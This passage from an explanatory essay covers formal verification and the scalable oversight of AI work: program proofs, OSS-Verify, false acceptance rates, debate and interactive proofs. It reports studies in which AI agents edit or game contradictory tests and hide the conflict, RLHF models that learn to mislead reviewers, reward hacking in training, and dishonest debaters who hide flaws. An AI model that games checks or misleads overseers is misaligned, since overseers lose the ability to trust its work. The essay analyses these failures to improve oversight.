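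Maurer rejected the claim that proofs wouldn't carry over to new versions, because the proofs of unchanged subroutines would still hold. He also had a story about someone getting excited over a program proof. A colleague couldn't prove that a certain sorting program always stopped. The program works through a list of 100 numbers, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. After a swap it usually steps back one place, so its position I moves both up and down. Maurer had left and was about a mile down the interstate when he realised that he should count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order. He hurried back to tell his colleague. After some experimenting, he settled on this quantity:

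2U − I + 99

If the program makes no swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. If it swaps and steps back, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1. If it swaps at the start of the list, it moves forward instead, and the quantity falls by 3. The quantity is a whole number that can't go below zero while the program is running, so the program must eventually stop.

The story shows that program proofs can contain interesting ideas, but De Millo and colleagues had already conceded this for short algorithms. Their doubts were about billing systems and operating systems, where nobody had yet completed a proof.

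Thirty years later, *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) concluded that those predictions had largely proved wrong. By then researchers had verified hardware components, parts of operating systems and several compilers, including CompCert, which translates C. Asperti and colleagues also thought the 1979 paper had overestimated how long formal proofs must be, since a proof can cite earlier theorems without expanding them down to the axioms.

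They agreed that mathematics and programming are both social activities, but argued that a proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A computer can do the certifying while people do the explaining. The main obstacle was labour. They cited an estimate that formalizing one page of textbook mathematics takes a week.

### What AI has changed

Software proofs took a lot of labour too. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, spent about two person-years building it and twenty verifying it. The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

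The work on CompCert did produce a more reliable compiler. A 2011 paper on Csmith, a tool that found hundreds of compiler bugs, reported that every other compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code. Csmith found no such errors in the verified parts of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

AI can now write proofs on a scale that would have been impractical for people. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The following month, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a software verification project called OSS-Verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*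 (2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines.

OSS-Verify avoids the work of writing specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses, the short programs that developers already have for fuzzing their libraries. It works in four steps:

1. It compiles the library and its harness into a single program, with extra checks that turn illegal memory accesses into crashes.
2. It automatically generates a theorem, which is that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
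3. Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the system generates a new theorem for the repaired version.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Anthropic's verification project found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to try.

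These results undermine the parts of the 1979 case that depended on human effort. A proof of real software can now be useful even if it is far too long for anyone to read, because a kernel checks it. An AI agent can also redo the proof when the program changes, so changes no longer make proofs impractical, though each new proof still takes computing power.

The logical objections still apply. Someone has to decide what to prove, and an AI agent that writes both the program and its specification can make the same mistake in each.

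### Bugs that survive a proof

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three formally verified distributed systems, which are systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong results to users. False assumptions caused the bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, so the proofs had worked where they applied.

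AI-written software can fail in similar ways. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote almost entirely in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The collection includes encryption routines, the protocol that protects web traffic and a messaging program. The tool GNATprove proved all 49,280 facts that its checks required.

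Those facts differed in strength. For a few basic components, such as the AES cipher, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right function. For the newer encryption methods and most of the communication protocols, it proved only that the code is free of certain run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, so the code could still compute the wrong function.

This happened with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two computers derive their encryption keys by joining four pieces of data and scrambling the result. The standard requires the order K, H, X, session identifier, but the agent's code used K, X, H, session identifier. Every proof succeeded because nobody had asked for a proof that the order was correct. The opening handshake also worked because it didn't depend on these keys. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted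 message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and it probably wouldn't have appeared between two copies of the agent's program.

Another routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which was right for the smallest version of the encryption method but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded again, and the code passed the standard test examples for the smallest version. The test examples for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

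Philipp also lists risks that the proofs don't cover. A routine that always gives the right answer may reveal a secret through the time it takes. GNATprove analyzes the source code, so the compiler could introduce a bug afterward. OSS-Verify proves facts about the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler, but it does rely on a mathematical model of how the processor and operating system behave.

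The agents saved a lot of labour, though the evidence is a single comparison that Philipp calls illustrative. For one encryption method, supervising the agents took about six hours, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 when Philipp includes review and preparing the agents' instructions.

Lim and colleagues found a different gap in OSS-Verify. A proof about a fuzz harness covers only how that harness uses the library. They illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads data in pieces. Suppose a file has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40. The library returns them and records that it has reached position 40. If the program then asks for another 40, it should get only the 24 that remain. But the library compares the request with the total size, 64, so it copies 40 bytes, including 16 from memory beyond the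 end of the file.

The fuzz harness opens the file, reads once and closes it. A single read always starts at position 0, so comparing the request with the total size happens to be correct. The theorem is true for every input, and a proof checker's kernel would be right to accept its proof, but any ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose a broader harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read, read, close", and runs any sequence the library's rules allow. It has to skip forbidden sequences, such as reading a file after closing it, because a crash there would be the caller's fault. Proving that this harness never crashes requires a loop invariant, which in the example is that the position never goes past the end of the file. The second read breaks this invariant, so attempting the proof would expose the bug.

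Lim and colleagues built such harnesses for 29 of the libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs. The original harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the functions a library offers, and the new ones called 89.3%. Even calling every function wouldn't guarantee a thorough proof, since the harness in the example calls all three of its library's functions and still misses the bug. They also saw new bugs when they used their harnesses for ordinary testing, though they don't report how many. Nobody has yet proved the broader theorems, which are harder because they cover sequences of any length.

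### When AI writes the specification

SWE-Proof measures how much a good specification helps. Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using AI agents that could see the official fixes and tests. Each specification had to accept a version of the official fix and reject both the original buggy code and most mutants of the fix. AI auditors then looked for correct programs that the specification would reject and wrong ones that it would accept.

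They gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verification tools.

| What the model had | Patches that passed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|
| No extra help | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The places in the code that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |
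| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Passing the tests was again weaker evidence than it seemed. An AI auditor tried to write new tests that the official fix would pass and the model's patch would fail. With no extra help, the share of problems with a patch that survived fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. That 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 problems and amounts to about 32% of the patches that had passed, not about a quarter, as Ma and colleagues describe it. Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, because a patch can differ from the official fix on a point that the request left open.

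The specification in English led to the most passes, but only 80.0% of the problems had a patch that also survived the auditor's tests. With formal specifications, 94.2% had a patch that passed the tests and matched a program that the verifier had proved correct. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap left by the tests. That is plausible, but the two groups of patches faced different checks. The auditor could use any input on which the patch and the official fix differed, while the verifier could catch only violations of the specification.

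Writing its own specification didn't help the model at all. This fits the 1979 objection about independence, because a model that misunderstands the request can put the same misunderstanding into both its specification and its code.

In a separate test, the model wrote only specifications and small programs that met them. On average, 56% of the specifications passed an audit for five kinds of fault. By far the most common fault was failing to cover all the behaviour the request required, which occurred in 42.5% of the specifications. Ma and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness. The Django patch, for example, updated one function but omitted a needed change to another. If a specification had covered only the function the agent changed, a verifier could have proved the incomplete patch correct.

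The quality of a specification still helped predict whether the patch would pass the benchmark's tests. When the model wrote both the specification and the patch, 92.3% of the specifications for failing patches failed the audit, compared with 50.5% of those for passing patches. These figures imply that about 97% of the patches whose specification passed the audit also passed the tests, compared with about 75% of the others. An overseer could therefore learn something about a patch by auditing its specification, without reading the patch. But the auditors were AI models, and the benchmark's tests are weak.

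The 95.1% result is better evidence of the value of a good specification than of what an overseer could expect in practice. Ma and colleagues had the official fixes to work from, while an overseer with a new request has only the request. Meyer considers writing precise requirements about as hard as programming. People can give programmers vague requirements because programmers fill the gaps with common sense. He recommends developing the specification and the program together in small steps and using failed proofs to find mistakes in either. AI can propose parts of both, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want.

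### What people still have to judge

An overseer who receives an OSS-Verify proof needs to know what the harness does, what the theorem covers and whether the model of the program's environment is realistic, but doesn't need to read the proof's 600,000 lines.

An environment model describes everything outside the code under examination, such as the inputs it may receive and the functions it calls. The model must allow everything that can happen. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) gives the example of a function that normally returns zero or a positive number but returns a negative one when its input is −32,768. A model that always returned zero or more would be wrong for only one of 65,536 inputs, but it could let a verifier prove that an error never occurs even though that one input causes it. If a model allows too much, the verifier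 will report errors that can't happen.

AI can help build these models. Shanmuganathan and colleagues gave an agent three old bugs from the widely used programs curl and libuv, and it built models that let a verifier find all three. A separate check on the models prevented 11 false alarms. However, the verifier could prove only one of the developers' three repaired versions safe and reached no verdict on the other two.

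The version the verifier proved safe came from libuv. The original fault there was in the specification, a check inside the program that rejected the last valid character in Unicode, the international standard for text. The rest of the code handled that character correctly. The verifier could show that the code and the check were inconsistent, but someone who knew the standard had to decide which was wrong.

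For well-known standards, some of this judgement could be made once and shared. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written ones. With such a specification, the misordered SSH keys would have caused a proof to fail. In one OSS-Verify case, according to OpenNET, Claude went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard. A company's discount rules have no such standard, so the overseer has to ask the people who set them.

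Reviewing what a proof covers can be too much work. Most of Lim and colleagues' harnesses were short enough to review easily, but the team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness covering all of a library's functions would be too large to review properly. An overseer could have a valid proof about such a library and still be unable to tell whether it proved the right thing.

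## When the AI is trained or selected to pass the check

Overseers usually measure a check's false acceptance rate on mistakes that somebody made while trying to get the answer right. That rate can badly understate the risk when an AI system makes many attempts and submits one that passes, or when its developers trained it by rewarding passes, because in both cases the output reaches the overseer partly because it passes the check.

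### Choosing the outputs that pass

As before, let p be the chance that an attempt is right. If f is the false acceptance rate and the check passes every right answer, the earlier formula for accepted answers becomes

share of accepted outputs that are right = p / [p + (1 − p)f]

The table compares a check that passes 2% of wrong outputs with one that passes one in a million, the illustrative figure used earlier for a proof that several kernels have checked.

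| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted outputs that are right, f = 2% | Accepted outputs that are right, f = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 99.9996% |
| 1% | 34% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99.9% |

A producer with a 1% success rate can still look productive, because the overseer may see only the attempt that passed the check. If the check passes 2% of wrong attempts, the producer needs about 34 attempts on average to get one through, and that one is wrong about two times in three.

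An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose an AI system is right on 20% of its attempts and keeps trying each task until an answer passes the check. If all the tasks are equally hard, 93% of the accepted answers are right. But if the system is right 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, only 49% of the accepted answers are right, because every task it can't solve eventually yields a wrong answer that passes.

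Real tasks vary like this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed published data in which the small model Llama-3-8B had tried each of 128 maths problems 10,000 times. On average, 27% of its attempts were right, but it almost never solved 44 of the problems. With enough attempts, at least one right answer turned up for 98% of the problems. But submitting the most common answer gave the right one only about 43% of the time, and extra attempts didn't help.

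### How the false acceptance rate rises

Selecting for answers that pass the check does harm even if f stays the same, and training can also raise f. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. If the reward is for passing the check, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and is right 1% of the time, and the check passes 2% of wrong outputs. The 10 right answers pass, and so do about 20 of the 990 wrong ones. If the developers then train the model until it produces only outputs like those 30, it will be right a third of the time, up from 1%. But all its wrong outputs will pass, so f will have risen from 2% to 100%. Training wouldn't normally go this far, but it pushes in this direction. An overseer who measured f before training would still believe it was 2%.

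When a proof kernel checks the model's output, almost everything that earns a reward is a valid proof, so the model mostly learns to prove things. The remaining dangers are a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim, or a kernel bug like the one in July 2026.

The false acceptance rate can also rise without any training on the check. Iyengar looked at programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using the original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the rate rose steadily with ability across all 17, and a second set of problems showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that weak models' wrong programs fail on almost any input, while strong models'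 wrong programs fail only in unusual cases.

A higher f doesn't necessarily make a stronger model's accepted work worse. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, but only 3% of GPT-4o's. The problem arises when the overseer gives the stronger model harder tasks. If GPT-4o were right only 10% of the time on those and f stayed at 31%, then 74% of its accepted programs would be wrong.

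Some checks give a score instead of a pass or fail, and an overseer can adjust the pass mark. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which are AI models that score answers. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of them passed more of a larger model's wrong answers than of a smaller one's. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of wrong answers each fool three in four judges, and the rest each fool one in 20. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote of very many judges accepts 60%, because every answer that fools most judges is now accepted. Suppose also that the judges all accept the same 90% of right answers, so voting doesn't change that rate. If 40% of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from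 56% with one judge to 50% with the vote.

With real judges, the harm was much smaller. Iyengar used eight AI judges on maths problems, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The overall success rate barely changed. On difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer blind spots, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

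### Judging code without running it

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared running a program's tests with asking an AI judge to score the program by reading it. One model wrote 32 or more programs for each problem, and the judge picked the one it scored highest.

When the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose between two programs, its picks scored 84% as high on the tests as picks made using the tests themselves. With 32 programs to choose from, that figure fell to 73%. For a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. These figures come from 60 easy Python problems, and the weaker judge showed a similar decline on 18 others.

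The weaker judge rated one program 0.53 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its test results justified. That program was the most overrated of 32 ordinary attempts, none of which was meant to fool the judges. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong programs, most of the programs were correct. Collecting many unintentional mistakes was a better way to get deceptive programs.

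They also trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on similar Python problems. They rewarded it in four ways and ran the tests throughout training to measure how good its programs were. The scorer in the first three rows is a simple statistical model that scores code from its features without running it.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final test score | Best test score during training |
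|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer that never changed | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Scorer updated with an AI judge's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Scorer updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed scorer, the reward kept rising while the programs became almost useless. The experiment is a clear example of training against a fixed check, but it used one small model, a deliberately weak scorer and a single run of each method. The test score also fell from 0.687 to 0.460 when the reward came from the tests themselves, so gaming the scorer can't explain the whole decline in the other runs.

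The experiment also counts any program that passes the tests as correct, so it can't show whether the model learned to write wrong programs that pass. That is a real possibility, since Iyengar found that some wrong programs pass the original tests for the same collection of problems.

### Tasks that no correct program can pass

Researchers can measure gaming directly by giving an AI agent a task and deliberately making its tests contradict the request. No correct program can pass these tests, so p is zero and every output that passes is wrong.

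*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests from two coding benchmarks so that correct code would fail, and told agents to follow the request and stop if they found a faulty test. The agents could see and edit the tests and submit several times. GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 realistic tasks from SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

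Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the request and one that contradicted it. They counted an attempt as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the contradictory one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. The three models that cheated reported the conflict clearly in only 27% of attempts, although they recognised it in their written reasoning in 95%.

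*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports pass rates on ImpossibleBench puzzles of 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet's score of zero in the other experiment evidently didn't carry over to different tasks and instructions.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, so an agent could reasonably wonder which mattered more. Either way, an overseer who relies on the tests gets a program that passes but does the wrong thing. These rates also don't measure how often an agent games the tests when an honest solution exists.

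### From human approval to automatic checks

When people do the checking, training can make their check less reliable. Developers have long trained language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested its effect on reviewers who had between three and ten minutes for each answer. Training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models were much weaker than today's, and reviewers with more time might have done better.

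The effect depends on what the training rewards. Reddy M and Karmakar cite 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues in which models that learned to convince a weaker AI checker wrote reasoning that people found easier to check. That training also updated the checker, so the models weren't exploiting one fixed set of weaknesses.

Much recent training uses automatic checks such as tests, and these have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an audit of training tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. About half of the task environments rewarded unintended shortcuts or left them available. Anthropic had tested these environments with older, less capable models, which missed some of the shortcuts, and had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. It has removed the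 affected environments until it can fix them.

The figures were better for coding tasks, where Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But in a related comparison, every model tried to cheat in 20% to 28% of episodes. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, counted the cases, so the figures leave out any cheating it failed to recognise.

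### What an overseer can do

The easiest step is to tell the AI system what to do if the request and the check conflict. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority, cheating fell to zero in 280 attempts across seven models. In ImpossibleBench, the strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory puzzles from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still passed 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

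Letting the agent stop and ask a human for help worked better on those tasks. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. None of this helps with a mistake the AI hasn't noticed.

**Hidden checks.** An agent can't tailor its work to tests it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, pass rates on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their ordinary performance but allowed gaming.

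Hidden tests can also show how much the visible ones overstate a program's quality. In *SpecBench* (2026), both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests on long coding tasks. Even the strongest scored lower on the hidden tests, and the weaker models scored much lower. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and scores dropped more on hidden data in runs that an AI judge had labelled as gaming than in other runs. The judge had seen the hidden scores, however, so the larger drop doesn't independently confirm its labels.

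A hidden check adds more when it catches mistakes that the visible tests miss. Suppose p, the share of outputs that are right, is 1%, and the visible tests pass 2% of wrong outputs. If the hidden tests also pass 2% of the wrong outputs that remain, the share of accepted outputs that are right rises from 34% to 96%. If the hidden tests pass half of the remaining wrong outputs, that share rises only to 50%. The overseer should also use the hidden tests sparingly, because if the agent can keep resubmitting until it passes them, its output will have been selected to pass the hidden tests too.

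A developer can keep correcting a check while the model trains against it. In Reddy M and Karmakar's training run, the final test score was 0.397 when the scorer was updated with test results from 10% of the model's recent programs, compared with 0.063 when the scorer never changed. Updating it with an AI judge's verdicts helped less, probably because the verdicts were often wrong.

Corrections have to address the particular mistakes that get past the check. In a separate experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar adjusted a judge's scores so that they matched the test results on average. This didn't change which program the judge ranked first, and it raised the scores of the most overrated programs even further. Showing the judge a list of its past errors made its scores less accurate.

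Iyengar recommends measuring f again whenever the generator changes, and Anthropic's audit shows what can go wrong otherwise. The new measurement should use wrong outputs that the new model produces after training, with the same number of retries it will have in practice. An overseer with only weaker models can still do part of this work. When Anthropic gave weaker models much more computing time and better instructions and tools, they discovered more of the shortcuts that later models use.

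The hard part is finding wrong outputs to test the check on, because the overseer may not be able to recognise them. Impossible tasks help, because any output that passes must be wrong. The overseer can mix some in with ordinary work, but a model may behave differently when it has no honest way to succeed, so the results are only a rough guide to f on other tasks.

The number of wrong outputs tested also limits how small the overseer can show f to be. If a check rejects all of 150 independent wrong outputs, the overseer can be about 95% confident that f is below 2%. To be equally confident that f is below one in a million, the overseer would need the check to reject all of about three million. Confidence in a proof kernel therefore has to come mainly from understanding how it works and from rechecking proofs with independent kernels.

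## Using AI helpers to judge work beyond the overseer

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work alone can get help from other AI systems. In the simplest method, called critique, one AI writes an answer, another looks for flaws, and the overseer checks each flaw it reports. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and the critic reports that it returns 0 for the list −5, −3. The overseer can run the program on that list and see the mistake without understanding the code. If the critic reports nothing, the program may still have flaws that the critic missed.

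*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also reported some problems that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and the overseer decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One AI writes the code, and the other reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation.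 The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The overseer can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

A short debate can settle a long argument because each exchange narrows the dispute. If two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, one can point to the half that contains the mistake, then to the half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the overseer checks it.

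Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets an efficient judge settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate also depends on one debater being truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this assumption particularly worrying. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training would reward honesty.

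### Questioning a single prover

An interactive proof needs only one AI system, called the prover. The overseer, or a simple program acting for them, asks the prover random questions that it is likely to answer incorrectly if its claim is false.

Freivalds' check shows how much randomness can help. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. Repeating the work in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The overseer can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million.

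If C is wrong in even one place, the comparison shows a mismatch at least half the time. Some entry of AB − C is not zero, and that entry is multiplied by one of the random digits in r. Changing only that digit from 0 to 1 changes the result, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. A wrong C passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. In longer interactive proofs, the verifier extends this idea by asking the prover follow-up questions.

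Ordinary spot checks are much weaker than Freivalds' check, because each question in Freivalds' check involves every entry in the table. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, the organiser has to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding the problem.

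Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking. Every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail, as with flaky tests.

For a fully specified calculation, a single prover can convince an efficient verifier of anything that debate can settle. But the classical proof of this result doesn't work if the calculation relies on something outside itself, such as a person's judgement or the web. Debate still works in that case, and Chen and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to it for AI safety.

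### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater knows which half contains the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), which reported on debates between people about physics problems, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number. Fast tests show that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who denies this can split the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges and claim that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. Someone who could always tell would reach the factor after about a thousand repeated splits. A wrong guess leads to a range with no factor, where all the dishonest debater's further claims are true.

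Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of a factor test. Their physics examples were harder to dismiss. In those examples, the dishonest debater chooses an intermediate claim that is probably true if the final answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The mistake may then be in the claim or in the step from the claim to the answer. By repeating this for each part, the debater hides the mistake in a large tree of claims.

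A judge can't identify the dishonest argument by length alone, because honest arguments were long too. Two honest arguments each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

Spot checks are also unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random finds it only 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough for such a search to find a flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws.

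A formal proof avoids this problem because the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to know which one is wrong. In Lean, the dishonest debater would have to prove that each range contains no factor, and no such proof exists for the range that contains one. Checking every step is also practical, even for a proof as long as the Riemann one. But a kernel can't check a step such as "this clause is fair to both parties". A person or AI system has to judge it, and will sometimes be wrong.

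### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to the problem by changing who has to find the mistake. Their debate has a prover, which defends a claim, and an estimator, which judges how likely its parts are to be true:

1. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each combination of them is to be true, which also gives a probability for each one.
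3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses points if it is wrong. Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that the whole claim is false. If the prover picks a part and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages zero. Hiding the flaw therefore no longer helps the prover, which has to know which part is false to gain points on average.

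Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. However, the computation required grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten, so practical debates would need splits with few parts.

An honest prover is sure to do well only if it can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so the doubt about it is at most four times the chance of error in each study.

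An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is far more fragile, because a 0.1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. For such arguments, the method may reject a correct claim or save little work compared with checking every step. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability.

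### Robust computations and rewinding

Chen and colleagues try to avoid relying on a truthful debater. No single-prover method can work efficiently for every task that depends on outside judgements, because if one wrong judgement can change the result, the overseer may have to check every judgement. Chen and colleagues therefore require the task to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the judgements change.

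Suppose an AI labels 10,000 customer-service replies as good or bad, and the overseer wants to know whether more than half are good. If only 45% are good, the AI has to mislabel more than 5% of all the replies to make the answer yes. Rechecking 59 random replies gives the overseer a 95% chance of finding a false label, and the same would be true with ten million replies. An interactive proof can confirm the rest of the calculation.

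The overseer also has to stop the prover from adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the overseer saves the prover's state, asks a question, and restores that state before asking the next, so the prover has no memory of the earlier question. This limits a cheating prover's chance of success to one in three, and repeating the method makes that chance as small as the overseer likes.

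They tried the method on calculations that used up to 67 million judgements by a small image classifier. The overseer needed to consult the classifier about 76 times to have less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. For the largest calculation, checking took an eighth as long as the calculation itself, excluding a one-time preparation step. But 76 random checks can give that much confidence only if the result would stay the same unless about 30% of the judgements were wrong, and few important tasks could tolerate that many errors.

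Rewinding also fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't restore, so an AI agent with access to files or the web would have to work in a sealed environment that the overseer could reset completely. The procedure being checked must also be written out in full, so the method suits a fixed calculation that someone runs many times.

Tasks that combine many roughly equal pieces of evidence could meet the robustness condition, such as estimating the quality of a large dataset or deciding what most studies show. The examples that motivated these papers are less convincing. Chen and colleagues mention a long legal contract in which every passage must be right, but one bad clause can ruin a contract. Guan and colleagues mention using hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company broke, but a single memo may prove a violation.

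Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't solve the problem with the contract, because if five people judge each of 200 passages, three false answers out of 1,000 can still hide a bad clause. The overseer would have to recheck about 630 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the three, which is more work than reading all 200 passages once.

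### When the judge lacks information and when it lacks skill

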